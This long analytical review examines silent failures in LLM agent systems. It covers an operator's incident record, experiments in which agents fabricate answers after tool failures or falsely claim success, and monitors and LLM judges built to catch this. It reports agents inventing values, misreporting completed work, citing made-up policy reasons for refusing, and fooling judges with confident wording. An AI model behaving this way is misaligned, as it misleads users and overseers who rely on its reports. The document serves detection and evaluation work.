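The 60-day figure seems to run until the operators understood the cause. They must have known about the failure earlier, because they spent several weeks testing six explanations for it, and Wu elsewhere calls the same episode a 60-day investigation. If a silence span ends when a person learns of the failure, this one was shorter than 60 days. The lower end of the range is also imprecise. One class E incident was a nine-hour outage of the gateway, the process that handles messages. All three of its alarms failed, one because a quiet-hours filter suppressed notifications even on the emergency channel. The record supports only a rough range of several hours to several weeks.

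Wu also claims that how long a failure goes unnoticed depends on the kind of mechanism and not on how complex the code is. Ordinary bugs show up in a test or on the next run, whereas faults in permissions, deployment or the monitoring itself can go unnoticed for weeks because no test covers them. The individual cases fit this claim, since none of the failing parts was complicated and the problem was usually in how two simple parts worked together. But Wu doesn't measure complexity or report a statistical test, and the top of the range comes from a single incident. The system was only three months old when the study closed, so no failure in the record could have lasted longer than that.

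### How much a person's reading found

Wu reports that a person looking at the system's output as a user found about 70% of the silent failures, while unit tests and pre-deployment checks found almost none. The person typically noticed that a digest looked shallow, that a message had arrived in two windows instead of one, or that yesterday's analysis had never come.

Because of this, the operators set aside 30 minutes a week for user-view observation, during which nobody may write code. They check how many alerts are noise, how late messages arrive, how much information the messages contain and how good the replies are. Wu writes that the operators continued to find more in these sessions than the automated checks did, but does not say how many sessions they held or how many faults they found.

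The near-zero share for tests follows from the rules for inclusion. An incident qualified only if the automated indicators looked healthy, so a fault that a test caught never entered the record. In a hypothetical case, if tests stopped 300 faults before they reached the user and missed 22, they would have caught 93% of all faults and still scored zero in this corpus. Wu concedes that this part of the result is partly tautological.

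The contrast with "4,286 tests and 827 checks" is also weaker than it looks because those are totals from June. By then the operators had spent two months adding checks in response to the incidents, so an incident in April got past a smaller set. In addition, 67 governance checks had been running an empty piece of code for months and passing every time. If all 67 are among the 827, that is 8% of the total. The operators found this through sabotage validation, when someone broke a rule on purpose and the new check for it still passed.

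The 70% doesn't follow from selection in the same way, because people could have found these failures by reading logs or code instead. But the figure is still rough. Wu labels the shares "qualitative", and the same table lists two other channels as "high" and "rising" instead of giving percentages. It is also unclear whether the 70% refers to the 22 incidents or to the 28 or more occasions in the looser tally. Wu and the coding assistant judged how each failure was discovered, without an independent rater.

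*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), a follow-up paper on an attempt to automate the reading of delivered content, provides data to test the 70% figure. The same two operators labelled 24 incidents, the original 22 and two later ones, by whether a program that reads this content could have detected the fault. They answered yes for 3, partly for 5 and no for 16. The 16 left no false or odd text to read. If 70% means about 15 of the 22 incidents, at least 7 of those 15 were discovered in some way other than by judging what a text said. For instance, a person may have noticed that a message was missing.

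A simple program can detect a missing digest, as the artifact-existence check does. Judging whether a digest is shallow or false is much harder to automate, and going by these labels, it could have helped in at most a third of the incidents. Those include the platform crisis and the false release, which may well be the ones that would harm readers most.

Wu, who read the output, knew what every job should deliver and when, and suggests that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. The share also depends on where people look for failures. Wu's follow-up reports that between 18 August and 30 September, the operators searched the system's own monitoring code and found a series of silent failures that no reader of the output could have seen. One alarm for a total loss of the LLM service searched a log for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. Its unit test passed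 because the test supplied the phrase itself. If the operators had searched their code this thoroughly in April, reading the output would probably have accounted for a smaller share of discoveries.

Several cases in the record support a more modest claim, that a person who knows a system well can read its output and find failures that a large set of checks missed. The record doesn't support using 70% as an estimate for another system, and Wu doesn't offer it as one.

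### Audits as regression checks

Partway through the study, the operators audited their governance checks against the first 15 incidents. For each incident, they asked whether the checks already in place could have caught it, why they hadn't, and whether the checks added afterwards would block the same kind of failure.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Existing checks would have caught it fully | 0 of 15 |
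| Existing checks gave a partial early warning | 2 of 15 |
| Existing checks had never covered that kind of problem | 12 of 15 |
| New checks block at least half of a recurrence | 13 of 15 |

Wu concludes that audits prevent regressions (the return of old faults) but do not predict new ones. The finding that existing checks caught 0 of the 15 silent failures at the start is poor evidence for this, because a failure caught at the start would have had no silent phase and would not have been among the 15. The result would have been zero, or nearly so, however good the checks were.

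The 12 of 15 figure supports Wu's conclusion better than the headline figure does. The operators judged that these 12 incidents fell in areas where nobody had thought to write a check, so correcting the existing checks or adding more of the same kinds would not have caught them.

The figure of 13 out of 15 (87%) includes incidents that the new checks only partly block. It also relies on the operators' assessment of the checks, because most of these failures had no chance to recur. A separate exercise provides some experimental support. The operators deliberately recreated 10 known incidents and tried 6 new ways of breaking the system that they suspected would go unnoticed. The checks caught all 16 only after the operators had added checks for the problems that the 6 new attempts exposed. Regression checks are meant to catch known failures, so this result provides little evidence about whether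 they would catch an unfamiliar one.

Outsiders can examine much of this because Wu has published the 22 postmortems, the tests and the scanners. Wu has also released the governance software separately as *openclaw-ontology-engine*. That package's description gives the same totals for rules and scanners, but it comes from the project itself, so it doesn't independently confirm the incidents.

### Rates from other studies

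Wu's record can't give a failure rate because it doesn't include the number of successful runs. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks on two security-focused datasets and confirmed 170 silent failures, or about 17%, in which an agent's code passed its unit tests but fell short on security. That rate can't be applied to a news digest, where the task is different and there are often no tests of the content. The study does show that work can pass its checks and still be wrong often enough for researchers to count the cases in a fixed set of runs.

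*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) also claims to use production data. It draws on more than 100,000 agent interactions and divides silent failures into five types, with frequencies given to a tenth of a percent. The taxonomy does not explain how the failures were sampled or classified, and the paper proposes its author's own engineering product as the remedy. Its definition covers only failures without an external trigger, which would exclude the platform crisis. These percentages cannot be soundly compared with Wu's counts.

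### Failures that were still silent in June

Every incident in the record had ended its silence by the time the study closed, so the longest silences are unknown, as Wu notes.

At least one failure that was probably silent during the study has since been found. According to Wu's follow-up, the operators discovered on 28 September 2026 that two jobs had been saving empty notes for about five months. The jobs called the program that writes to the knowledge base with options it didn't recognise. The program threw away the content, saved a note containing only the name of the first option, printed "recorded" and returned a success code. It did this 327 times, and the notes went into the weekly review and the nightly analysis. Five months before 28 September is late April, so the fault was probably already active while the operators were writing postmortems about failures of the same kind.

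The incident lasted about two and a half times as long as the longest span in the original record. It was discovered when the owner asked an unrelated question about the data and a count that should have been positive came back as zero. Neither the weekly sessions nor the tests had exposed it.

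## Experiments on what agents say when a tool fails

In Wu's record, an agent turned error messages from one broken job into a false story about a platform crisis. Two large studies from 2026 broke tools on purpose to measure how often models make things up when a tool fails. Both found that agents make up more when a broken tool's response looks normal, but their results conflict on what happens when the response reports an error.

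In a *declared failure*, the tool's response reports that something went wrong, such as a timeout or a refused login. In an *undeclared failure*, the response looks successful, but its content is missing, incomplete or wrong.

### 2,100 runs with broken tools

For *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built a test environment with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command shell. They wrote 30 tasks, which each need a minimum of two to seven tool calls. Each task has a known right answer and another way to reach it if the first tool fails. A program breaks the first call that matches a target chosen for the task. After a temporary fault, such as a timeout, a retry has a 50% chance of working. Other faults, such as a denied permission, last for the whole run.

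Four models attempted the tasks: Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B (a small and a larger open model from Meta), DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model ran every task three times with each applicable fault, which made 2,100 runs. An LLM judge compared the final answers with the truth. It marked answers that stated a wrong or unsupported value as fabricated, and answers that reported the data was unavailable or gave no result as honest failures. Two other judges agreed with each other on 94% of a sample of runs.

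Overall, 45.6% of runs ended in a correct answer, 37.1% in an honest failure and 17.3% in fabrication. The type of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
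| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command failed | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

With partial data, the tool returns a shortened but plausible result. One agent received only half of the rows but reported a total revenue "across all rows" of 32,000, when the true total was 48,750. A person who saw the 32,000 figure in a weekly report would have no reason to doubt it.

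Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model, but their figures show that the model also matters a good deal. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of runs, while the other three models did so in 19% to 26%. Claude Haiku gave almost as many correct answers as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often.

The 38.3% for partial data probably understates the risk when data really is missing. The fault was applied in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for instance because the call returned only one row, and those runs still count towards the total. But an agent that adds up complete data wrongly also asserts a wrong value, so ordinary mistakes count as fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues also ran the tasks without faults but don't report how often the agents were wrong in those runs, so the 17.3% can't all be attributed to broken tools.

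In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested seven models on the same tasks with and without one wrong argument in the first tool call, such as Manchester instead of London. The wrong argument raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. The rate without the error is probably higher than an operator would see, because the models were mostly older and the test software didn't show them which parameters the tools expected.

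### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues propose that agents fabricate through *silent ingestion*, in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid on first contact, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on it. This differs from fabricating under pressure after several failed attempts. In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication.

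They also report that agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs with at most one retry of a visibly failing call, but in only 7.0% of runs with three or more. This comparison exaggerates any benefit of retrying, because a call that returns partial data never visibly fails, so every run with partial data falls into the low-retry group and raises its rate. When the tool denied access outright, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

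A second experiment is more convincing because it changed only the content of the response. The tasks, the affected call and the duration of the fault stayed the same.

| Content of the response | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| Valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| Explicit denial | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

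Compared with partial data, the denial led to fewer fabrications and more correct answers, while the share of honest failures hardly changed. Agents that knew one source was unavailable presumably looked for another. Similarly, an agent that receives half of the council's pages may write a short digest that reads as complete, whereas one that receives an error may check the local paper instead.

Letting the model reason before it acts also reduces fabrication. Removing the written reasoning step raised the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. An instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value lowered the rate to 13.7%. The instruction worked for denied permissions, where the rate fell from 15% to 6%. It didn't work for partial data, which an agent can report only if it notices the gap, and the rate there went from 38% to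 40%.

### A monitor that intervenes

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor to catch fabrications before the agent submits its answer. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents. Once an error has appeared in a run, the monitor reviews every step and can add instructions to the agent's next turn, up to five times. It then puts the final answer through four checks:

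1. *Grounding.* Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and objects if none of them appears there.
2. *Surface.* If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. *Recompute.* For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved and objects if the two differ. This happens before any grounding objection, because a correct total need not appear in any tool output.
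4. *Drift.* An LLM checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

The agent can revise its answer once after an objection. An earlier version of the check only asked an LLM whether the answer was fabricated. It raised 118 objections, including 46 to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones.

With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Honest failures also fell, from 37.1% to 33.0%, so the agents weren't just refusing more often. Advice from a stronger model probably explains part of the gain. Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers rose from 19% to 39%. Claude Haiku fabricated less, but its correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

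The monitor would not have caught the revenue error, because 32,000 is the exact sum of the rows the agent received and so passes the recompute check. With the monitor, fabrication on partial data fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, mainly because it is triggered by an error that partial data doesn't produce.

Gurram tested a cheaper monitor that consists only of rules. It withholds an answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool output. On tasks with a verifiable result, it withheld 186 answers from GPT-4o-mini. Without the monitor, the model got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong, but withholding 186 answers at random would be expected to catch 130 wrong ones. List numbering and parts of dates, among other things, triggered the number rule. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor is better designed because it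 recalculates totals and allows a revision, but any rule that withholds output should still have to catch more wrong answers than random withholding would.

Neither monitor is a read-only observer, because one writes into the agent's context and the other blocks its output.

### Answers to declared and undeclared failures

The second large study, *Fabrication After Tool Failure* by Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), reduced the task to a single lookup. Each of its 1,024 questions asked for one value from a fictional company system, such as an account balance. The model had to call a tool to get the value, and every call returned the same unusable content. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given a short prompt to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

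In one condition, the tool returns a status of "ok" and a balance of `#Zx!!`. An honest answer reports that the account service returned an unreadable value. A fabrication gives a balance, either an invented one such as $4,182.30 or `#Zx!!` itself. An unfaithful refusal invents a reason, for example that the model isn't able to access balances. The dishonest rate is

(fabrications + unfaithful refusals) / all trials.

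Sethi and colleagues calculated it for the 688 questions that fell within the tool's stated purpose, because a model can truthfully decline to answer the others.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| "ok" with a redacted value | 45.3% |
| "ok" with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "ok" with an outdated or expired value | 18.6% |
| "ok" without the needed field | 14.0% |
| "ok" with an empty result | 8.1% |
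| "ok" with a response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Server error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 0.0% |

The rate of dishonest answers was 14.10% overall and averaged 18.8% across the six undeclared failures, so the 45.3% for redacted values is unusually high. The two declared failures produced no dishonest answers in 172, but if those answers were independent, a true rate of up to about 1.7% would still be compatible with that result. With a more neutral prompt, each declared failure produced one dishonest answer out of 86.

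The 45.3% also includes answers that aren't believable. A model that gives the balance as "[REDACTED]" counts as fabricating, just like one that invents a figure, and Sethi and colleagues don't report how many answers were of each kind. A resident would notice the error if a digest said the council had approved a budget of "[REDACTED]", but probably not if it gave an invented amount.

The two studies tested different kinds of shortened data, which may explain why they also seem to disagree about its effect. Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the value, so the model could detect that it had nothing to report. In the revenue example, the agent received many rows but not all of them.

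Empty results, which a broken search often returns, led to dishonest answers 8.1% of the time in one study and fabrication 19.8% of the time in the other. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models empty, incomplete or malformed data with a success code and counted 56.6% of 396 answers as fabrication. The higher rate is probably due partly to stricter scoring. Singh counts "there is no profile data available" as fabrication because it presents a failed lookup as a real absence of data. A digest that reports that there is no council news while its search is down makes the same mistake, so the strict count is useful to an operator, but it isn't directly comparable with the other two percentages.

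Singh also added a sentence about privacy and data security to the prompt. Refusals with an invented policy reason rose from 1 of 396 answers to 15 of 380. Such refusals are still rare, but they would lead an operator to look for a rule that doesn't exist instead of a broken tool.

### A status line before the answer

Sethi and colleagues then added a prompt instruction for the model to print either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer. The instruction defined failure as errors, empty or null results, redacted or unreadable values, and data with the wrong structure. The rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.10% (97 answers) to 0.87% (6 answers). Ninety-two answers improved and one got worse.

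Two other instructions, which told the model to verify the data but did not ask for a status line, reduced the rate only to 4.51% and 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. They may be right, but the list in the successful instruction covers nearly every failure in the test, and the paper doesn't give the wording of the other two instructions. Testing the list without the status line would show how much each contributes to the improvement.

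The instruction also worked, though less well, when the researchers added it to the standard prompts of three agent frameworks. The rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'. They used three other models in parts of the study but tested the status line only with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its effect on other models is unknown.

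When the model printed FAILED, at least 99.69% of its answers were honest. When it omitted the line, between 45.8% and 49.1% were fabrications. The first figure does not measure false alarms, because every tool response in the test was unusable and a model that always printed FAILED would have been right every time. The paper reports no runs with usable tool responses, which an operator would need before relying on the line.

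### Refusing to publish without an OK

A scheduled job can read the status line before it publishes anything. In this sketch, `output` is the model's full response:

```
status, _, digest = output.partition("\n")
if status.strip() == "retrieval_status: OK" and digest.strip():
    publish(digest)
else:
    save_for_review(output)
    alert_owner("Digest held: no OK status")
    publish("Today's digest is delayed.")
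```

The script publishes the digest only if the status line reads OK, and removes that line before publishing. It treats a missing line as a failure because so many answers without one were false. With Hermes's `[CRON_FAILURE]` marker, by contrast, the digest still goes out if the model omits the marker. When a digest is withheld, the script, rather than the model, gives readers a fixed notice so they don't assume there was nothing to report that day.

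The drawback would be false alarms. If the model wrongly printed FAILED on 2% of good days, the script would hold a daily digest about seven times a year. The operator could read the held text and release it.

The council digest also has several sources, and one status line can't describe them all. If the council's website fails and the local paper's works, both OK and FAILED are partly wrong. The prompt could ask for one line per source. Where possible, it is better for the code that fetches the pages to check them. Sethi and colleagues suggest turning undeclared failures into declared ones before the model sees them. The code could return an error if a page contains a login form, if its date is a week old, or if the search doesn't find a page that always exists.

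The line offers little protection against partial data that looks complete, because the model would print OK whenever the retrieval appeared to have worked. Checking the number of items retrieved against a known total would have exposed the revenue error, but nobody knows in advance how many news items a council will produce.

### Why the two studies clash on declared failures

After a timeout, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest answers in Sethi and colleagues' main test, while Kaynar and colleagues' agents fabricated in 14.7% of runs. For refused logins and denied permissions, their rates were 13.2% and 15.3%. The studies differ in at least four ways that could explain the difference in timeout results.

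| | Sethi and colleagues | Kaynar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | One lookup | At least two to seven tool calls |
| Another route to the answer | None | One in every task |
| Models behind the figure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Four models, pooled |
| Ordinary mistakes with good data | Can't occur | Count as fabrication |
| Invented reason for refusing | Counts as dishonest | Counts as an honest failure |

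How often agents fabricated depended in large part on the model. In the experiment that varied only the content, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated after an explicit denial, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 33% of runs. The pooled rate across all four models was 16.0%, which implies that the other two averaged about 15%, so fabrication wasn't limited to Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model.

Mazumder and Lia (2026) found a similar split using *AgentCheck*, which tests how agents handle broken tools. They tested five agents with timeouts, server errors and denied permissions. Four agents, two built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one on DeepSeek V4 Pro and one on GPT-4.1 mini, passed a combined 118 of 120 scenarios. The fifth, built on Llama 3.3 70B, passed 16 of 30, including only 3 of the 10 with timeouts. In one scenario, a tool that checks cron schedules timed out, and the agent reported that the schedule was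 valid and that it had created the job.

Scoring also matters, because some of the answers Kaynar and colleagues counted as fabrications must be ordinary errors, but it is unlikely to explain everything. Telling the model not to make up values cut fabrication after a denied permission from 15% to 6%, and that instruction wouldn't make a model better at arithmetic.

Task length and the second route remain as possible explanations. When a single lookup fails, the model can only admit it or make something up. An agent in a longer task can go on to find the wrong file and answer confidently from it. These explanations seem likely, but nobody has varied the features one at a time. A digest with several sources is closer to the longer tasks, so an operator shouldn't expect zero fabrication after a declared failure, especially with a small model.

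The experiments agree much more on undeclared failures. The five agents Mazumder and Lia tested passed only 95 of 200 scenarios with outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. When asked for India's current population, three of the five gave the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion as the latest, although the tool's response included the year. A digest built on last week's page would likewise present old information as current.

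Automatic retries raised the Llama agent's score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10 but didn't help with outdated data, where the score went from 4 to 3. Retries also appeared to fix denied permissions, but they won't fix an expired password, because the test breaks one call and lets the retry reach the working tool.

### Newer models and false confirmations

Both large studies used short tasks and mostly small or older models. The researchers could count fabrications because, unlike the operator of a news digest, they knew every right answer. No agent ran on a schedule or sent its output to readers. The fabrication rates therefore don't predict how often a daily digest will contain something false or whether its subscribers will notice.

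*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, on airline and retail customer service. Each model faced faults only on tasks it had already solved without them, which removes many of the ordinary mistakes that complicate Kaynar and colleagues' figures. In one fault, the tool returned a success message without making the requested change to a flight reservation. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false confirmation, for example by telling the customer that the flight had been changed.

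The models differed widely in how often they relied on the false confirmation. GPT-5.6 Luna looked at the stored reservation before using the result in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false confirmation in one. GPT-5.6 Terra relied on it in all 25 of its runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in all 30, and Claude Sonnet 5 in at least 26 of 27. Neither using a newer model nor seeing a good result from another model in the same family therefore guarantees that an agent won't rely on a false confirmation.

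Agents relied on the false confirmation much less often when they checked the reservation first, but they still did so in 17 of the 57 runs in which they saw the unchanged reservation before using the result. Whether agents checked also depended on a cue in the interface to read the reservation back. In a matched comparison, removing that cue raised reliance on the false confirmation from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. For an agent that publishes, the equivalent cue would be an instruction to open the public page after posting, though a script could do that more reliably.

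In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent relied on the confirmation before seeing that the reservation was unchanged, it no longer stood by the false claim at the end. That helps somewhat in a conversation with one customer, but a digest may already have reached 300 residents by then.

Another fault dated a return flight before the outbound flight. The agent had both dates but used the impossible one in all 149 runs. A person might well catch this kind of error by reading the itinerary as the traveller would.

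Agents also claim success after failures that nobody injected. In *AutomationBench* (2026), a test of office tasks, Claude Opus declared success in 72% of the tasks it failed, Gemini in 91% and GPT-5.4 in 84%. In a typical case, the model handled only some of the 12 emails on a list and then reported that it was done. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives a much lower figure, labelling 2.5% of 648 consistent failures "hallucinated success", but that label covers only actions that the model reported and never carried out, and each failure gets a single label. A model that skipped data it was given and then announced success could instead be counted under missing information, which accounts for 21.9% of the failures.

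## Tests of automated detectors of false success

Agents often report success after a tool has failed, and an operator with many runs wants software to find the false reports. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) defines *false success* as a mismatch between an agent's claim that it completed a task and the state of the environment. For example, an airline agent might confirm a refund when the database has no record of one.

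### How often agents claimed success falsely

Advani's main source is tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. After each run, a program compares the final state of the environment with the state the task required. Advani collected 9,876 runs from eight model families, and 1,730 of those runs had failed. A failed run counted as a false success if its last message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and no admission of failure, such as "I cannot". This rule gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. In a sample of 200, human labels matched the rule's labels 91.5% of the time.

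| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes among failed runs | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | About 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | About 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | About 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state independently of the agent. Advani suggests that this may discourage false claims but doesn't treat it as proven, because only one domain in the benchmark works this way. The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers.

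The second source, AppWorld, has agents carry out tasks in simulated email, payment and music apps. Each agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and separate tests check what it changed. Advani kept 1,879 failed runs from two agent designs that sometimes admit failure. The agent had written "success" in 75.8% of them. By Advani's counts, these designs wrote "success" in 2,014 runs in total, so about 71% of their success reports were false. The models were old, and the newest was GPT-4o. In tau2-bench, about 7% of success reports were false, assuming every successful run also claimed success.

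### What AUROC measures

A detector usually gives each run a suspicion score, and the operator sets the threshold for raising an alert. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate bad runs from good ones, independent of that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

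Suppose a detector scores two false successes 0.9 and 0.4, and two true successes 0.6 and 0.2. The false success has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of one false and one true success, so the AUROC is 0.75.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common bad runs are. This makes it useful for comparing detectors, but an operator can't use it to predict how many alerts will be correct.

### The cues that misled LLM judges

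Advani tested five LLM judges with five prompts on a sample of about 300 tau2-bench runs. The prompts included a checklist, a step-by-step review, and versions that removed the agent's last message or all of its text from the record. The highest AUROC for separating false from true successes was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the agent's last message. With the message, its AUROC was 0.576.

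Three judges also received the task's specification, including the expected actions. This helped Sonnet somewhat, raising its score from 0.576 to 0.632 when the prompt included the last message. Advani instead compares 0.632 with Sonnet's best score, 0.640, and concludes that judges don't lack information. That comparison isn't fair, because the prompt with the specification also included the last message. Still, 0.632 is poor for a judge that could compare the expected actions with the recorded ones.

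Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs with such language 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs with admissions of failure, regardless of the outcome. Among failed runs, the judges usually considered honest failures worse than false successes. They did so even when they couldn't see the agent's text, so wording can't be the whole explanation. The tool calls may have given a similar impression, for instance if an honest agent transferred the customer to a person.

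In AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, Advani found that judges took long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of success. Every run in that test had failed, so a judge that correctly gave them all the same verdict would have had an AUROC of 0.5. The best judge's AUROC of 0.54 is therefore not evidence that the judges failed.

The judges in these tests date from 2024 and 2025. Newer judges also had trouble in *Time to REFLECT* (2026), for which researchers at Yale University and IBM planted single faults in the work of research agents. Fourteen judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 200 reports with and without a fault. The best judge gave the sound version a higher score in 47.5% of pairs. Ties counted as misses, so a result below 50% doesn't mean the judge did worse than guessing, but a score that stays the same when a fault is added can't be used to detect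 that fault.

### Classifiers that count words

Advani also trained simple classifiers to separate false from true successes. They count the words and two-word phrases in a run, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn which combinations go with false success. The method, TF-IDF, is decades old and involves no LLM. Advani combined it with two standard statistical models, logistic regression and boosted decision trees, and tested both on increasingly unfamiliar runs:

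| Test runs | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Tasks absent from the training data | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Airline after training on retail, or the reverse | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The scores on new tasks are well above the best judge's 0.64, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. But the comparison favours the classifiers in at least two ways.

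The first is the mix of domains. Telecom supplied 44% of the true successes but only 15 of the 616 false ones, so a rule that labelled every telecom run a true success and every other run a false one would reach an AUROC of about 0.71 without using any evidence of what the agent did. Advani balanced the judges' sample across domains, which makes this shortcut less useful there.

The second is how Advani defined the labels. A run whose last message contains "I cannot" can be labelled a true success but not a false one, so the phrase automatically rules out a false success. It is also among the boosted trees' most useful features. Advani found that removing the 30 most useful features hardly changed the score, but that test used a random sample, where the classifier could also recognise tasks it had seen in training.

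Advani also reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. When each flagged 10% of its runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%. But false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and nearly half of the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could have found only about 21% of the false successes.

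The classifier for AppWorld, which uses the sequence of calls instead of words, reached 0.95. Its test, like the judges', contained only failed runs, so the classifier was separating agents that had written "success" from agents that had written "fail". An operator could do that by reading the status field. The 0.95 is therefore not evidence that the classifier can tell a false success from a true one.

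### Finding the step that went wrong

A detector that also showed where a run went wrong would save the operator some reading. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this called TRAVERSE, with 1,423 runs on software repair, terminal tasks and biological data analysis, some as long as 200 steps. For each failed run, annotators marked the earliest wrong decision that led the agent away from a solution.

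Six large models tried to find that step. The best identified the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps in about half of the failed runs of each type. It found the exact step in 63.2% of failed biology runs, but there were only 38 of these, and the biology runs are much shorter.

The models were better at deciding whether a run had failed at all, though they raised many false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 98% of the failed terminal runs, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 80% of the successful ones. Its alerts were only slightly more precise than flagging every run, since 79% of the runs it flagged had failed, compared with 75% of all terminal runs. On software repair, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failures.

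Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs with a label for every step. They write that it finds the first mistake better than the large models do, but the preprint's text gives no score for this and still contains unfilled placeholders. The reported success rate on terminal tasks was 90.2% when Scout chose the best of several attempts, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose and 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. This helps an agent that can try a task several times, but choosing among attempts is different from deciding whether the only edition of a digest is bad.

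All these models read the full trace, usually with the agent's reasoning, so an operator would have to store the trace for every run. Checking only the end would miss many failures, because the last step looked correct in about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs. Subscribers can't use this method because they have only the digest.

### A stricter judge

LLM judges can do much better than those Advani tested. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built one for agents that operate websites. It writes the criteria for success before it looks at the run, then selects the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. It accepted 1% of failed runs as successful in one test set and 8% in another, while two earlier judges accepted 22% to 60%. Even with the same underlying model, the earlier judges agreed less with people overall.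 The new judge also found failures that people had missed. After reading its reasoning, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

But it rejected 32% of the good runs in the first set and 31% in the second. This strictness matters less when developers select successful runs to train a model on, because they only lose some good examples, but it is a serious drawback in an alarm. *CUA-Universe* (2026) describes a judge for 16 desktop and command-line applications that avoided this problem. People confirmed 475 of the 480 runs it accepted as full successes and found only 25 full successes among 480 that it rejected. A judge's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the task and the evidence it has.

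### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose 1% of artifacts are bad, and a detector catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 artifacts, 100 are bad and the detector catches 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 80 of its 575 alerts, or about 14%, are right. In general, if *p* is the share of bad artifacts, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of good ones it flags, then the share of alerts that are right is

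*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The next table applies this formula to the published results, again assuming that 1% of artifacts are bad. The last column is for one daily job.

| Detector and test | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged | Alerts that are right | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 5% | 14% | 18 |
| Advani's word classifier, customer service | 72% | 5% | 12% | 19 |
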